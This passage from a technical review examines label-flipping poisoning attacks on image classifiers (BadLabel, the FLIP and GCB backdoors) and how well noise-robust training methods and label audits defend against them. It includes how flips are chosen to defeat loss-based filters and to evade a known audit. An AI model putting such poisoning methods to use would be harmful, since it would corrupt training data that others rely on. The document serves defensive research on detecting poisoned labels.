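With the worst possible filter, the network trains on 25% wrong labels at a flip rate of 20%, which is not much worse than using no filter. It trains on 67% wrong labels at a flip rate of 40%, and on only wrong labels from 50% upward. The accuracy of a method built on such a filter can therefore drop sharply somewhere between flip rates of 20% and 60%, even if it declines gradually over the same range when the flips are random.

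DivideMix splits the training examples into two groups by loss, without a fixed discard rate, and treats the lower-loss group as clean. When that group consists mainly of flipped labels, the algorithm keeps those labels and replaces many of the correct ones with predictions from networks that have learned the attacker's pattern.

### The test of 11 methods

Zhang and colleagues ran 11 noise-robust methods on BadLabel and on ordinary noise. The table shows five of them on CIFAR-10, each at its best epoch: Co-teaching, DivideMix, Peer Loss, ProMix and SOP. Peer Loss subtracts a term computed on randomly mismatched labels from the usual loss. ProMix selects examples whose labels match confident predictions, then gradually enlarges the selection. SOP gives every example extra parameters that can absorb a wrong label, so the network doesn't have to fit it.

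| Method | Random flips, 40% | Random flips, 60% | BadLabel, 20% | BadLabel, 40% | BadLabel, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.90% | 69.79% | 76.76% | 58.79% | 39.64% |
| Co-teaching | 84.80% | 58.25% | 80.41% | 56.81% | 14.42% |
| DivideMix | 95.08% | 94.80% | 84.81% | 58.44% | 28.38% |
| Peer Loss | 87.13% | 79.03% | 75.28% | 55.75% | 36.17% |
| ProMix | 96.98% | 90.80% | 94.95% | 48.36% | 24.87% |
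| SOP | 95.64% | 94.83% | 84.96% | 66.25% | 42.59% |

At a 20% BadLabel rate, eight of the 11 tools still beat the undefended network by at least two points. ProMix beats it by 18, recovering almost everything lost to the attack. Peer Loss scores slightly below the undefended network at all three BadLabel rates, though always within four points. This fits the earlier argument that a loss function cannot cancel flips that form a local majority.

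At 40% flips, only four of the 11 methods clearly help. Six others finish within about three points of the undefended network, and ProMix falls from best to worst, ten points below it. ProMix's early selections affect its later ones, which improve if the first examples it selects are mostly correct and get worse if those examples follow the attacker's pattern. Its accuracy also drops on MNIST, from 99.66% at 20% flips to 69.35% at 40%, compared with 74.37% for the undefended network at 40%.

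With 60% optimized flips, SOP is the only method clearly ahead of no defence, and only by three points. Co-teaching, ProMix and DivideMix do the most harm, and all three select a subset of labels to treat as correct. DivideMix scores 66 points lower than it does with random flips at the same rate. The attack is less clearly the cause of Co-teaching's collapse, because with 60% random flips Co-teaching already trails the undefended network's best epoch by more than 11 points.

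With 80% of the labels flipped, every method does worse than no defence. DivideMix reaches 6.87% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the network must have learned some of the attacker's labels.

Realistic noise does not produce anything like this. When Zhang and colleagues made the flips depend on the image in the standard way, with 60% of labels wrong, DivideMix still reached 81.59% accuracy, so testing it only on that benchmark would have given little warning of the damage optimized flips can do.

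The best-epoch figures also favour the tools, because finding the best epoch requires clean test data. DivideMix ends its 60% run at 16.21%. A defender without clean labels might stop training when accuracy on held-out recorded labels peaks. If the attacker flipped those labels too, this could select the network that has best learned the attack.

### CIFAR-100 is less one-sided

On CIFAR-100 with 60% of labels flipped, DivideMix's accuracy falls from 72.25% under random flips to 19.17% under BadLabel, barely better than the undefended network's 17.70%. Co-teaching does much worse than no defense, at 3.97%. Peer Loss makes little difference, at 19.53%, and SOP reaches 22.68%.

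With 40% of labels flipped, RoG, an older method, did almost as well against BadLabel's optimized flips as against random ones. It trains a network as usual, then replaces the final classifier by fitting one bell curve per class to the network's features while trying to ignore outliers. Its accuracy was 58.61% under BadLabel and 60.79% under random flips, both measured at the last epoch because Zhang and colleagues give no other figures for RoG. Under BadLabel, the undefended network finished at 34.90%, and the best of the other ten methods reached only 46.39% even at its best epoch.

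One possible reason is that a cluster of trucks labelled "frog" sits apart from the real frogs in feature space, so a fit that ignores outliers can exclude it. That would work only while real frogs outnumber the mislabelled trucks. RoG also did fairly well on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, with 64.20% accuracy, but at 60% noise it was level with no defence. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell to 25.74% at 60% noise.

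### Honest errors can reverse the order too

BadLabel is an extreme case of something that can happen without an attacker. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) had four image classifiers label degraded versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained new networks on the original photographs with those labels. Severe loss of contrast made 47.3% of the labels wrong, and the errors were concentrated in one class. The share of images labelled "cat" rose by 19 percentage points, and only about a quarter of the images with that label showed cats.

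Co-teaching reached 42.8% accuracy on these labels, against 59.1% for ordinary training. On another benchmark, where the error rate was almost the same (47.8%) but the errors were less concentrated, Co-teaching reached 65.8% and ordinary training 63.3%. The concentration of errors on one class probably contributed to the failure. Islam and colleagues attribute it to the wrong labels matching the degraded images, which makes them easy to fit, but this can't be the whole explanation because Co-teaching also failed on the undamaged photographs. DivideMix also did badly, but it trailed ordinary training on every set of labels, including the mild ones, so its results are weaker evidence about the effect of the noise's structure.

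In medical images, label errors that depend on the image have a milder version of BadLabel's effect on early learning. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports results on PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue, with half the labels wrong. At its best epoch, ordinary training reached 93.8% accuracy under random flips but only 76.6% under image-dependent errors. By the last epoch, the figures were 52.3% and 56.5%. Stopping at the best epoch therefore gained about 42 points under random flips but only 20 under image-dependent errors.

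Yuan, Feng and colleagues showed in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (2025) that wrong labels are particularly harmful to a network's performance when it learns them early in training. Their remedy, Early Cutting, uses the model's state later in training to check the examples selected earlier.

Yuan and colleagues' work may not carry over to BadLabel, because the network learns the wrong labels early for different reasons in the two cases. The examples they studied, such as trucks that look like automobiles, lie closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their true class in the features of a network at the start of training. BadLabel flips the labels of typical-looking trucks, and the network learns these early because so many similar trucks share the same wrong label.

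Dense clusters of wrong labels can also occur without an attack. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) examined human labelling errors using features from CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, and found that some errors form distinct clusters. A network can learn such a cluster as a pattern without memorising each example. A defender who finds a cluster has good reason to inspect it, but still has to work out whether it came from an attack or a common misunderstanding among annotators.

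### Robust DivideMix

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Robust DivideMix. Since the losses on the given labels no longer separate wrong labels from correct ones, the method perturbs each label adversarially at every epoch, in a direction that raises the loss. It uses the resulting losses to pick a small set of examples whose labels are mostly correct, then trains on the whole dataset with semi-supervised learning, as DivideMix does.

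The formula for cross-entropy shows how a perturbation can separate examples that have the same loss. Moving a label by a step of size λ in the direction of steepest increase adds

λ · Σ (log pₖ)²

to the loss, and this sum depends on the network's probabilities for every class, including those the label does not name. Take two examples with three possible classes, and suppose that the network gives each example's recorded label a probability of 0.6. Both have a loss of 0.51. For one of them, the other two classes have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.02, and for the other they have 0.2 each. With λ = 0.05, the losses become 1.34 and 0.78. The perturbation has exposed a difference that the original loss ignored. Whether that difference lines up with wrong and correct labels depends on the network and the noise, and on BadLabel Zhang and colleagues found that the two groups did come apart.

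The table compares the original and robust versions on CIFAR-10, again at the best epoch.

| Noise | DivideMix | Robust DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| BadLabel, 20% | 84.81% | 92.07% |
| BadLabel, 40% | 58.44% | 86.70% |
| BadLabel, 60% | 28.38% | 76.47% |
| BadLabel, 80% | 6.87% | 27.41% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 95.08% | 94.84% |
| Symmetric, 80% | 81.95% | 61.59% |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 94.82% | 91.77% |
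| Asymmetric, 40% | 94.20% | 86.88% |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | 85.84% | 89.71% |
| Instance-dependent, 60% | 81.59% | 78.12% |

The gains against BadLabel are large, although results at 40% and 60% noise varied by nearly four points between runs. They show that the labels still contained enough information to train a decent classifier, even when 60% of them were wrong and most existing methods did more harm than good.

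Robust DivideMix loses a moderate amount of accuracy on most other noise, but it loses 20 points on heavy symmetric noise and seven on asymmetric noise at 40%, the setting in which honest annotators confuse similar classes. A defender who expects ordinary mistakes would be better off with the original DivideMix. Zhang and colleagues average the results over all four noise types, and at 40% noise the robust version scores 89.53% against 83.39% for the original, but this average treats BadLabel as just as likely as each of the other three.

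Robust DivideMix isn't always the best defence against BadLabel. ProMix beats it on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise. On CIFAR-100, RoG's last-epoch accuracy is higher at both 20% noise (70.55% against 65.29%) and 40% noise (58.61% against 46.64%). Robust DivideMix leads on both datasets only at 60% and 80% noise.

A more basic problem is that Zhang and colleagues designed the attack and the defense together. BadLabel chooses flipped labels whose losses resemble those of correct labels when no one perturbs the labels during training. An attacker who knew about the perturbation could look for flips that also respond to it as correct labels do. Until someone runs that attack, the 86.70% measures only how well Robust DivideMix handles one known set of flips, and it could protect much less well against an attacker who adapts.

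### What later work took from BadLabel

Two later papers use Robust DivideMix as a baseline but don't test the BadLabel attack. *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2024) tests classifiers that must handle unfamiliar image styles and reject unfamiliar classes. *EReLiFM* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tests and repeats the earlier paper's baseline figures. Both papers list Robust DivideMix as "BadLabel". On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the "BadLabel" row shows 47.61% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped. This is Robust DivideMix's accuracy under random flips on a harder task, not a measure of the damage the attack does.

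Robust DivideMix was a middling baseline there, and EReLiFM reached 70.88%. But Peng and colleagues cluster examples by their loss histories and treat the cluster with the lower average loss as clean, an assumption BadLabel was designed to violate. They tested only symmetric and asymmetric noise, so EReLiFM's lead is not evidence that it would work against flips chosen to defeat it.

### The distance to a covert attack

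The smallest budget in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is 20%, or 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. FLIP plants a working backdoor with 1,000 to 1,500 flips, or 2% to 3%. An attacker who controls 60% of a dataset's labels has little need for a subtle attack, and a defender who checked 30 random labels by hand would quickly notice it, finding 18 wrong ones on average. With 3% of labels flipped, the same check would find only about one.

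The trend toward lower budgets is reassuring for overall accuracy. Between 20% and 60%, the undefended network lost about 0.9 points of accuracy for each additional percentage point of flipped labels. If that rate holds below 20%, a 3% budget would lower accuracy by about three points. Most of the tools were already helping at 20%. At 3%, even a completely reversed filter would leave only 3.1% wrong labels in the training data.

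Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a small attack. In the toy dataset, a small-loss filter reduced the total number of wrong labels but removed every correct label in the group of 40. Zhang and colleagues did not measure accuracy on chosen groups of images or the success rate of a trigger, so their experiments don't show whether ProMix, which handles 20% BadLabel noise almost perfectly, would stop a backdoor that needs only 3% of labels flipped. ProMix could remove most of the flips and still leave enough for the backdoor to work.

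The experiments show that loss is an unreliable signal when someone has chosen the flips, but other signals may hold up better. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* looks at where in the network an example's gradient falls, ignoring its size. It compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class and flags the example if another label would fit better. The test used human labels, 40% of which were wrong, and a network that had already fitted nearly all of them. Loss separated wrong from correct labels with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the gradient pattern reached 0.94 to 0.96.

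Those tests covered human, web and random errors. Against deliberately chosen flips, the method would depend on the class averages staying accurate. They would stay largely accurate in the toy dataset, because the 30 flipped examples make up only 6% of the examples labelled B. With 60% BadLabel noise, wrong labels would outnumber correct ones across the dataset, and many of the averages would reflect the attacker's clusters. The method could therefore work better against a small, covert attack than against the large ones that Zhang and colleagues tested.

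## Do label-error detectors find flips that plant a backdoor?

To catch a backdoor like FLIP's, a detector has to find the 2% or 3% of labels that are wrong. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends confident learning against backdoors that rely on wrong labels, to flag suspicious examples for human review or automatic removal.

Dey and Islam tested automatic removal against FLIP. They used confident learning to delete the images with the most suspicious labels, then retrained the model. It still classified 51.3% of triggered trucks as deer, down from 99.7% with no defence. For triggered dogs classified as cats, the rate fell from 94.7% to 67.3%. A simpler audit that deleted the same number of images reduced these rates to 0.2% and 25.7%.

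### How the audits worked

The experiments covered four attacks on CIFAR-10 (truck to deer, car to truck, dog to cat and cat to dog), each with 1,500 flips and the wave trigger. Each audit scored all 50,000 labels and deleted the most suspicious images. Dey and Islam then trained a new ResNet-32 on the rest and measured how often the trigger still worked.

The main audits read frozen features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. The neighbour check scores an image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that carry a different label. The centroid audit averages the features of all images with the same recorded label and computes

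suspicion = (similarity to the closest class average) − (similarity to the recorded class's average)

An image scores zero when its recorded class is also the closest, which is true of about 92% of the images. Flipped images contaminate the class averages, so the audit recomputes each average after dropping the 20% of the class furthest from it. Confident learning used the same features and, as is usual for that method, held-out probabilities.

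Because a defender does not know how many labels an attacker has flipped, Dey and Islam deleted every image whose label differed from those of more than half its neighbours. This removed 2,981 images in the truck attack and 2,728 in the dog attack. For each attack, they deleted the same number of images with each of the other audits.

| Audit on frozen features | Attack success, truck to deer | Attack success, dog to cat | Clean accuracy, truck to deer | Clean accuracy, dog to cat |
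|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Neighbour check | 8.6% | 53.6% | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Centroid audit | 0.2% | 25.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% |

Clean accuracy shows little of these differences. The network reaches 92.6% with no flips, so confident learning recovered about two of the three percentage points lost to the truck attack. A defender who tested only ordinary images would think the cleaning had mostly worked, even though the trigger still succeeded half the time.

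The centroid audit's advantage is consistent with the results on the toy dataset, where comparing the flips with a whole class looked more promising than comparing them with their neighbours.

### Why the detection scores mislead

Researchers usually rank detectors by AUROC or AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the detector's precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong), averaged as it flags more labels until it has caught every flip. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.03 here because 3% of the labels are wrong.

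On dog-to-cat flips, confident learning had a higher AUROC than the centroid audit (0.959 against 0.951) but only about half the AUPRC (0.353 against 0.727). This can happen, for example, if the detector with the higher AUROC ranks 2,000 correct labels above all 1,500 flips and the other 46,500 correct labels below them, while the detector with the higher AUPRC ranks 1,350 flips at the top and scatters the remaining 150 at random among the correct labels.

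| | 2,000 correct labels at the top | 1,350 flips at the top |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| AUPRC | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Flips left after deleting 2,728 images | 772 | about 146 |

In the left column, every flip still outranks 96% of the correct labels, which is all that AUROC measures, but the 2,000 false alarms take up most of the deletion budget. Confident learning's real ranking was less extreme, but it must also have had many correct labels near the top, some of them probably for ambiguous images of dogs and cats.

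Confident learning also makes more mistakes when wrong labels are concentrated in particular pairs of classes, even if nobody chose which images to mislabel. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* compares two versions of CIFAR-10, each with about 20% of its labels wrong. When the errors were spread randomly over all classes, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.998, and 96% of the labels it flagged were wrong. When each class was mislabeled only as one similar class, such as deer as horse, the figures fell to 0.919 and 77%. On CIFAR-100, with 40% of labels changed to a similar class, they were 0.691 and 56%.

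AUPRC is a better guide than AUROC here, since the centroid audit had the higher AUPRC in all four attacks. But detectors with similar AUPRCs can still leave very different trigger success rates. On truck to deer, the trigger succeeded 51.3% of the time after confident learning (AUPRC 0.584) and 8.6% after the neighbour check (AUPRC 0.614).

FLIP's own results suggest why. Jha and colleagues got a 54.9% success rate on trucks with 300 flips but only 12.4% with 150. The neighbour check caught 91.3% of the 1,500 flips, which leaves about 130. If leftover flips work about as well as the same number of fresh ones, the 51.3% success rate after confident learning corresponds to slightly under 300 leftover flips. Confident learning would then have caught about 80% of the flips but left enough to keep the backdoor working.

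Dey and Islam's own audits provide another example. A finer-grained version of the neighbour check had the better AUROC and AUPRC in both attacks but left more of the backdoor in place (11.4% against 8.6% for trucks, and 56.9% against 53.6% for dogs). These gaps are small enough to be chance, since the centroid audit's results on dogs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between training runs. The gaps of more than 40 points between confident learning and the centroid audit are much less likely to be chance.

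On car to truck, confident learning again had a slightly higher AUROC (0.961 against 0.959) and a much lower AUPRC (0.480 against 0.789). So in two of the four attacks, a defender who picked the audit with the higher AUROC would have had more than twice the attack success.

### The same check on different features

Many backdoor defences search the features of a model trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam tested how much the choice of features matters by changing only the features and keeping the flips and scoring rules fixed. For dog-to-cat flips, the neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 on features from the poisoned model, barely better than guessing, and 0.967 on frozen DINOv2 features.

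The comparison does not show whether a small network trained on CIFAR-10 would have poor features for this job even with correct labels. When the same network was trained on the correct labels and its features were used to check the flipped ones, the AUROC rose to 0.995. A real defender could not run this test, since it requires the correct labels, but it shows that the poisoned model's features were poor because the network had fitted the flips. The table gives the AUPRC for the same comparison.

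| Source of the features | Neighbour check, truck to deer | Neighbour check, dog to cat | Centroid audit, truck to deer | Centroid audit, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Frozen DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Frozen DINOv2, larger | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32 trained on correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

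The choice of features mattered more than the choice of score. Jha and colleagues had already seen the cause, which is that the features of the flipped images begin to merge with those of the attacker's class as training proceeds. A dog image labelled "cat" ends up close to real cat images in feature space, so its neighbours' labels match its own.

Ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* reports a test on human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. A vote among each image's ten nearest neighbours flagged 45.0% of the labels after two epochs of training but only 9.0% after 40.

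Frozen features do not help every method. Activation clustering looks for two distinct groups within each recorded class, rather than judging labels individually, and assumes that one group is poisoned. On the dog-to-cat flips, its AUROC within the "cat" class was 0.903 with the poisoned model's features. With DINOv2's features it was 0.122, so most flips ranked as less suspicious than correct labels. The poisoned model's features separate the two groups because that model has learned the backdoor. DINOv2 has not learned it, and clustering its features splits the class roughly in half, with little relation to the flips.

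### What it costs to catch 90% of the flips

A defender who has already trained a model can check its loss on every label without further training. On FLIP, filtering by loss removed many correctly labelled images along with the flips. The table shows how many correctly labelled images each method had to delete to catch 1,350 of the 1,500 flips.

| Method | Correct labels deleted, truck to deer | Correct labels deleted, dog to cat |
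|---|---|---|
| Centroid audit, frozen features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reached 90% |
| Loss of the trained model | 14,382 | 29,393 |

In the dog attack, the loss filter would delete about 60% of the correctly labelled images. A defender couldn't choose exactly these cut-offs, because finding the 90% point requires knowing which labels are wrong. But the cut-offs allow a fair comparison of how many correctly labelled images would be deleted.

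The test is harder on loss filters than normal use, because it measures the loss after the network has fit the flips, whereas Co-teaching and DivideMix use the loss during training. In the experiment with human errors, loss had an AUROC of 0.980 after two epochs and 0.757 after 40, so measuring it early might also work much better on FLIP. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that FLIP's backdoor took more than 20 epochs to form, which would give a filter that acts during training some time to work. Testing this would require running Co-teaching or DivideMix on FLIP's labels.

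Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE as the defence against FLIP. It builds on *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which showed that poisoned images can shift a class's features in a particular direction, which a standard matrix decomposition can find if the shift is large compared with the normal spread. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) explains that SPECTRE makes the shift stand out more by estimating the normal spread with robust statistics, which a minority of poisoned images cannot easily distort.

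In tests by Jha and colleagues, SPECTRE cut the attack's success rate with 1,500 flipped labels to 1.7%, while two older defences left it at 86.3% and 79.4%. With the other two triggers, SPECTRE left a success rate of at most 3.4%. Dey and Islam reproduced the main result, with 0.97% attack success. This makes their comparison with SPECTRE more convincing, because a poor reimplementation would have been easier to beat.

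SPECTRE is designed to set its number of deletions from the number of poisoned examples, which a defender does not know. Without that number, it had to remove 20% of every class, or 10,000 images, to get this result. The centroid audit removed 2,981, and the retrained model was 1.3 points more accurate. For dog-to-cat flips, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images and still left an attack success rate of 51.3%. The centroid audit deleted 2,728 and left an average rate of 24.3%. Clean accuracy after SPECTRE was 89.1%, no better than with no defence.

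SPECTRE does much better when given the attacker's target class. On dog to cat, it then caught 82.8% of the flips while deleting 1,739 correct labels, which is roughly competitive with the centroid audit. A human reviewer might be able to identify the target class from the neighbour check's list. For the dog attack, about 37% of that list was flips, so 50 of its images would include about 19 flipped labels, nearly all of them dogs labelled "cat". Detectors may therefore be more useful for revealing an attack to a reviewer, as the survey suggests, than for removing it automatically, although the experiments did not include a reviewer.

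The results for FLIP may not carry over to other backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* tested SPECTRE on an attack that also changes the images. SPECTRE performed well in some cases, but in others, including a test on CIFAR-10, it could not separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

Auditing with frozen features also takes less computing time. Running DINOv2 over the dataset took about 8% as long as training the ResNet-32, and computing the centroid scores then took a tenth of a second. SPECTRE needs a model already trained on the poisoned data, so the defender has to train twice.

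### Flips that look ordinary

The centroid audit removed the truck attack almost completely, but in the other three attacks it left about a quarter of the triggered images misclassified. Dey and Islam tried to predict this difference from the images and their correct labels, before running any attack. For each ordered pair of classes, they counted the images the attacker could relabel without making them look out of place. A dog image counts toward the dog-to-cat total if at least half of its 20 nearest neighbours in the frozen features are cats.

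| Attack | Ordinary-looking flips available | AUPRC of the centroid audit | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Detection got steadily worse as the number of ordinary-looking flips available to an attack rose, but the retrained models did not. The three attacks that had any such flips all ended near 24%, although one had more than three times as many as another. At best, the number seems to predict whether an attack will affect the retrained model, but not how strongly.

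The evidence for even that is thin. Of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 29 have a count of zero, and the researchers attacked only one of those 29. That pair could also differ from the three with counts above zero for other reasons. For instance, trucks and deer look nothing alike, whereas a model trained on correct labels already classifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. Ordinary confusion therefore accounts for about six of the 24.3 points in the last row.

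The count is probably best read as a measure of how much two classes overlap, not as a list of the flips that survive. In the truck attack, 150 flips achieved a success rate of only 12.4%, so 72 alone would be unlikely to reach 24.6%. The count also understates what an attacker can do, because flipped images that lie close together make one another's labels look normal. Since computing it requires correct labels, researchers can use it to choose which attacks to study, but defenders cannot use it to check whether a suspect dataset is safe.

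### When the attacker knows about the audit

In all these comparisons, the attacker chose flips without considering the audit. Dey and Islam also simulated an attacker who knew which audit the defender would use and chose flips to evade it. The centroid audit, which had done best in the ordinary tests, was the easiest to defeat. In the dog-to-cat test, it caught only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. The neighbour check, which had done worse in the ordinary tests, caught 58.5% of the same flips.

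Switching to an audit that the attacker had not prepared for gave almost no extra protection. In a further test, the attacker planned around the centroid audit, and the defender deleted 5% of the data and retrained. Although the neighbour check caught 45.0% of the flips and the centroid audit only 28.4%, attack success after retraining was 22.2% with the neighbour check and 24.2% with the centroid audit, a difference too small to separate from chance.

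Deletion reduced attack success by only four or five points in these tests. But avoiding the audit had already reduced the attacks' success to less than about 30% before the defender deleted anything, compared with 94.7% for ordinary FLIP. On truck to deer, where no ordinary-looking flips were available, avoiding the neighbour check reduced success to 0.2%. An audit could be worth running even if a prepared attacker gets most of the flips past it.

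It is uncertain how much an audit would weaken a determined attacker. The simulated attacker did not use every option a determined one would have, so these results show the most protection a defender could expect from these audits.

### How far the results generalise

The experiments used one dataset, one network, one flip budget and one working trigger. The dataset is a particular concern because DINOv2's frozen features separate CIFAR-10's classes so well that assigning each image the class of its nearest neighbours is correct 96.3% of the time. On medical scans, satellite pictures or photographs of factory parts, the features might not group images by class at all, which would leave the audits with little information for detecting flipped labels.

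The centroid audit also depended on the neighbour check to decide how many images to delete. When Dey and Islam applied the neighbour check's cut-off of 0.5 to a version of the centroid score, it flagged 61 images in the truck-to-deer attack and three in the dog-to-cat attack. A defender would therefore need another rule to decide which images to delete. A rule based only on the shape of the score distribution caught 88.3% of the truck-to-deer flips and 70.8% of the dog-to-cat flips, but nobody has retrained a model on the data left after those deletions.

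The results also cover only deletion, and not correcting suspicious labels or giving them less weight, which might keep more useful data.

### Tests on a different label-only backdoor

Xu and colleagues independently tested label-noise tools using their own attack, GCB. While FLIP works with a trigger the attacker has already picked, GCB uses a generative network to find one that occurs naturally in some training images, usually a variation in colour. The attacker then relabels the images that show it most strongly. On CIFAR-10, flipping 1% of the labels outside the target class (about 450 images) produced an attack success rate of 100%, and flipping 0.1% produced 98.5%.

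Cleanlab, the standard software for confident learning, did not isolate these flips because the model was at least as confident in many of the flipped labels as in many correct ones. Held-out predictions failed on the toy dataset for the same reason, since the model learns the attacker's rule from the other flipped images. Northcutt and colleagues include a case of this kind among confident learning's failure modes. If an example's recorded label is wrong but the model's probability for it reaches that class's threshold, the method can count the example in that class and accept the label as correct.

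Xu and colleagues also tried five methods for training on noisy labels, including DivideMix, and none was an effective defence. They suggest that the network learns a consistent but false rule from the flips, whereas these methods are designed for random noise. The network also learns the rule quickly. In ordinary training, GCB's backdoor was almost fully effective after four epochs, well within DivideMix's ten-epoch warm-up.

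They caution that the Cleanlab result applies to the model, data and settings they tested, and that other ways of cleaning labels might succeed. Frozen features from a pretrained model are an obvious candidate, and they helped against FLIP. They may not help against GCB, though, because its flipped images share a visible feature and a pretrained model could place them close together too.

The same study tested nine general backdoor defences against a version of FLIP whose trigger is meant to work on images of any class. Attack success averaged 53.2% across the defences. The most effective defence left attack success at 17.2%, with clean accuracy of 91.6%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which treats examples that the network learns unusually fast as suspect, left attack success at 99.0% and reduced clean accuracy to 50.0%.

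The two groups disagree about how dangerous FLIP is when the attacker guesses the victim's network wrongly. Jha and colleagues reported a 40% success rate on a vision transformer, while Xu and colleagues measured 3.4%, using 3% flips and the any-class version of the attack. The two setups differ in several ways, so the lower figure does not overturn the earlier result. Still, an audit's success against FLIP on one ResNet is weak evidence of how much protection a defender with a different network would need.

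## What can no method recover without trusted information?

The audits that worked best on FLIP used DINOv2, a model trained without the attacker's labels. For some attacks, no method can succeed with the suspect dataset alone, however much data or computing power it has, because honest labellers could have produced the same dataset.

### One dataset, two explanations

In the toy dataset, the attacked group has 40 images, 30 labelled B and 10 labelled A. All 40 actually belong to class A, and an attacker flipped 30 of the labels. But suppose A means "truck", B means "automobile" and the images show pickups. If the labellers' rule counted pickups as automobiles, the 30 B labels would be right and the 10 A labels would be honest mistakes.

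Both explanations produce the same 1,000 images with the same 1,000 labels, so any procedure that sees only the dataset behaves identically under both. If it changes the group's labels to A, it corrects them under the attack but makes correct labels wrong under the pickup rule. A randomized procedure that chooses A with probability p is right with probability p under the attack and 1 − p under the pickup rule, so it cannot be right more than half the time under both.

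A defender can still prefer one explanation to the other, usually the one that implies fewer wrong labels. Here that is the pickup rule, which implies ten wrong labels rather than 30. If the attacker flips all 40, the pickup rule implies none, and the group has no conflicting labels for a reviewer to notice.

Knowing the flip budget helps only if the budget is less than half the size of the group. If the defender knows that at most 19 labels are wrong, the majority label in a group of 40 must be right, since the alternative would require at least 21 errors. With a budget of 20, the attacker can split the group evenly, so either label could be correct. In general, m flips can make any group of up to 2m similar examples ambiguous.

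Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, used this kind of argument to prove a limit on all learning algorithms. Their attacker controls a random share η of the training examples and can replace both the input and the label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short version of the proof. Two candidate rules disagree on a single input, which makes up a share ε of the data. The attacker uses every example under their control to show that input with the wrong label. Correct copies then make up (1 − η)ε of the data and wrong copies make up η. These shares are equal when

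η = ε / (1 + ε)

and at that point the data look the same whichever rule is true. An attacker who controls one example in 11 can therefore prevent any algorithm from guaranteeing an error below 10%.

An attacker who can only flip labels, but can choose which ones, needs to corrupt a smaller share of the data than Kearns and Li's attacker, who can forge images but can't choose which examples to corrupt. Each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one, so flipping ε/2 of the labels is enough. For the group of 40, which makes up 4% of the data, that means 2% of the labels, whereas Kearns and Li's attacker needs 3.8% of the examples.

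Backdoors raise the same problem. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat. A model could learn the same association from a dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats. Some triggers arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ordinary photograph can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

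Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence must make an assumption about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples are distinguishable from clean ones in a network's features. Others assume that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A defender facing a label-only backdoor has even less evidence to work with, because every image is genuine.

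### What breaks the tie

Since the two explanations agree on everything in the dataset, only outside information can decide between them.

Verified labels are the most direct kind of trusted information. If a trusted expert looks at one image from the group and calls it a truck, that rules out the pickup rule, but finding the group is hard. An expert who checks about 70 of the 1,000 images at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one image from it. If the group makes up 0.1% of a large dataset, the expert needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance, and may find only one wrong label, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

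Frozen features from another model can show that the pickup resembles the trucks more than it resembles the automobiles. That resemblance determines the correct label only if the classes follow it. If the labellers counted pickups as automobiles, an audit based on frozen features would replace 30 correct labels with wrong ones.

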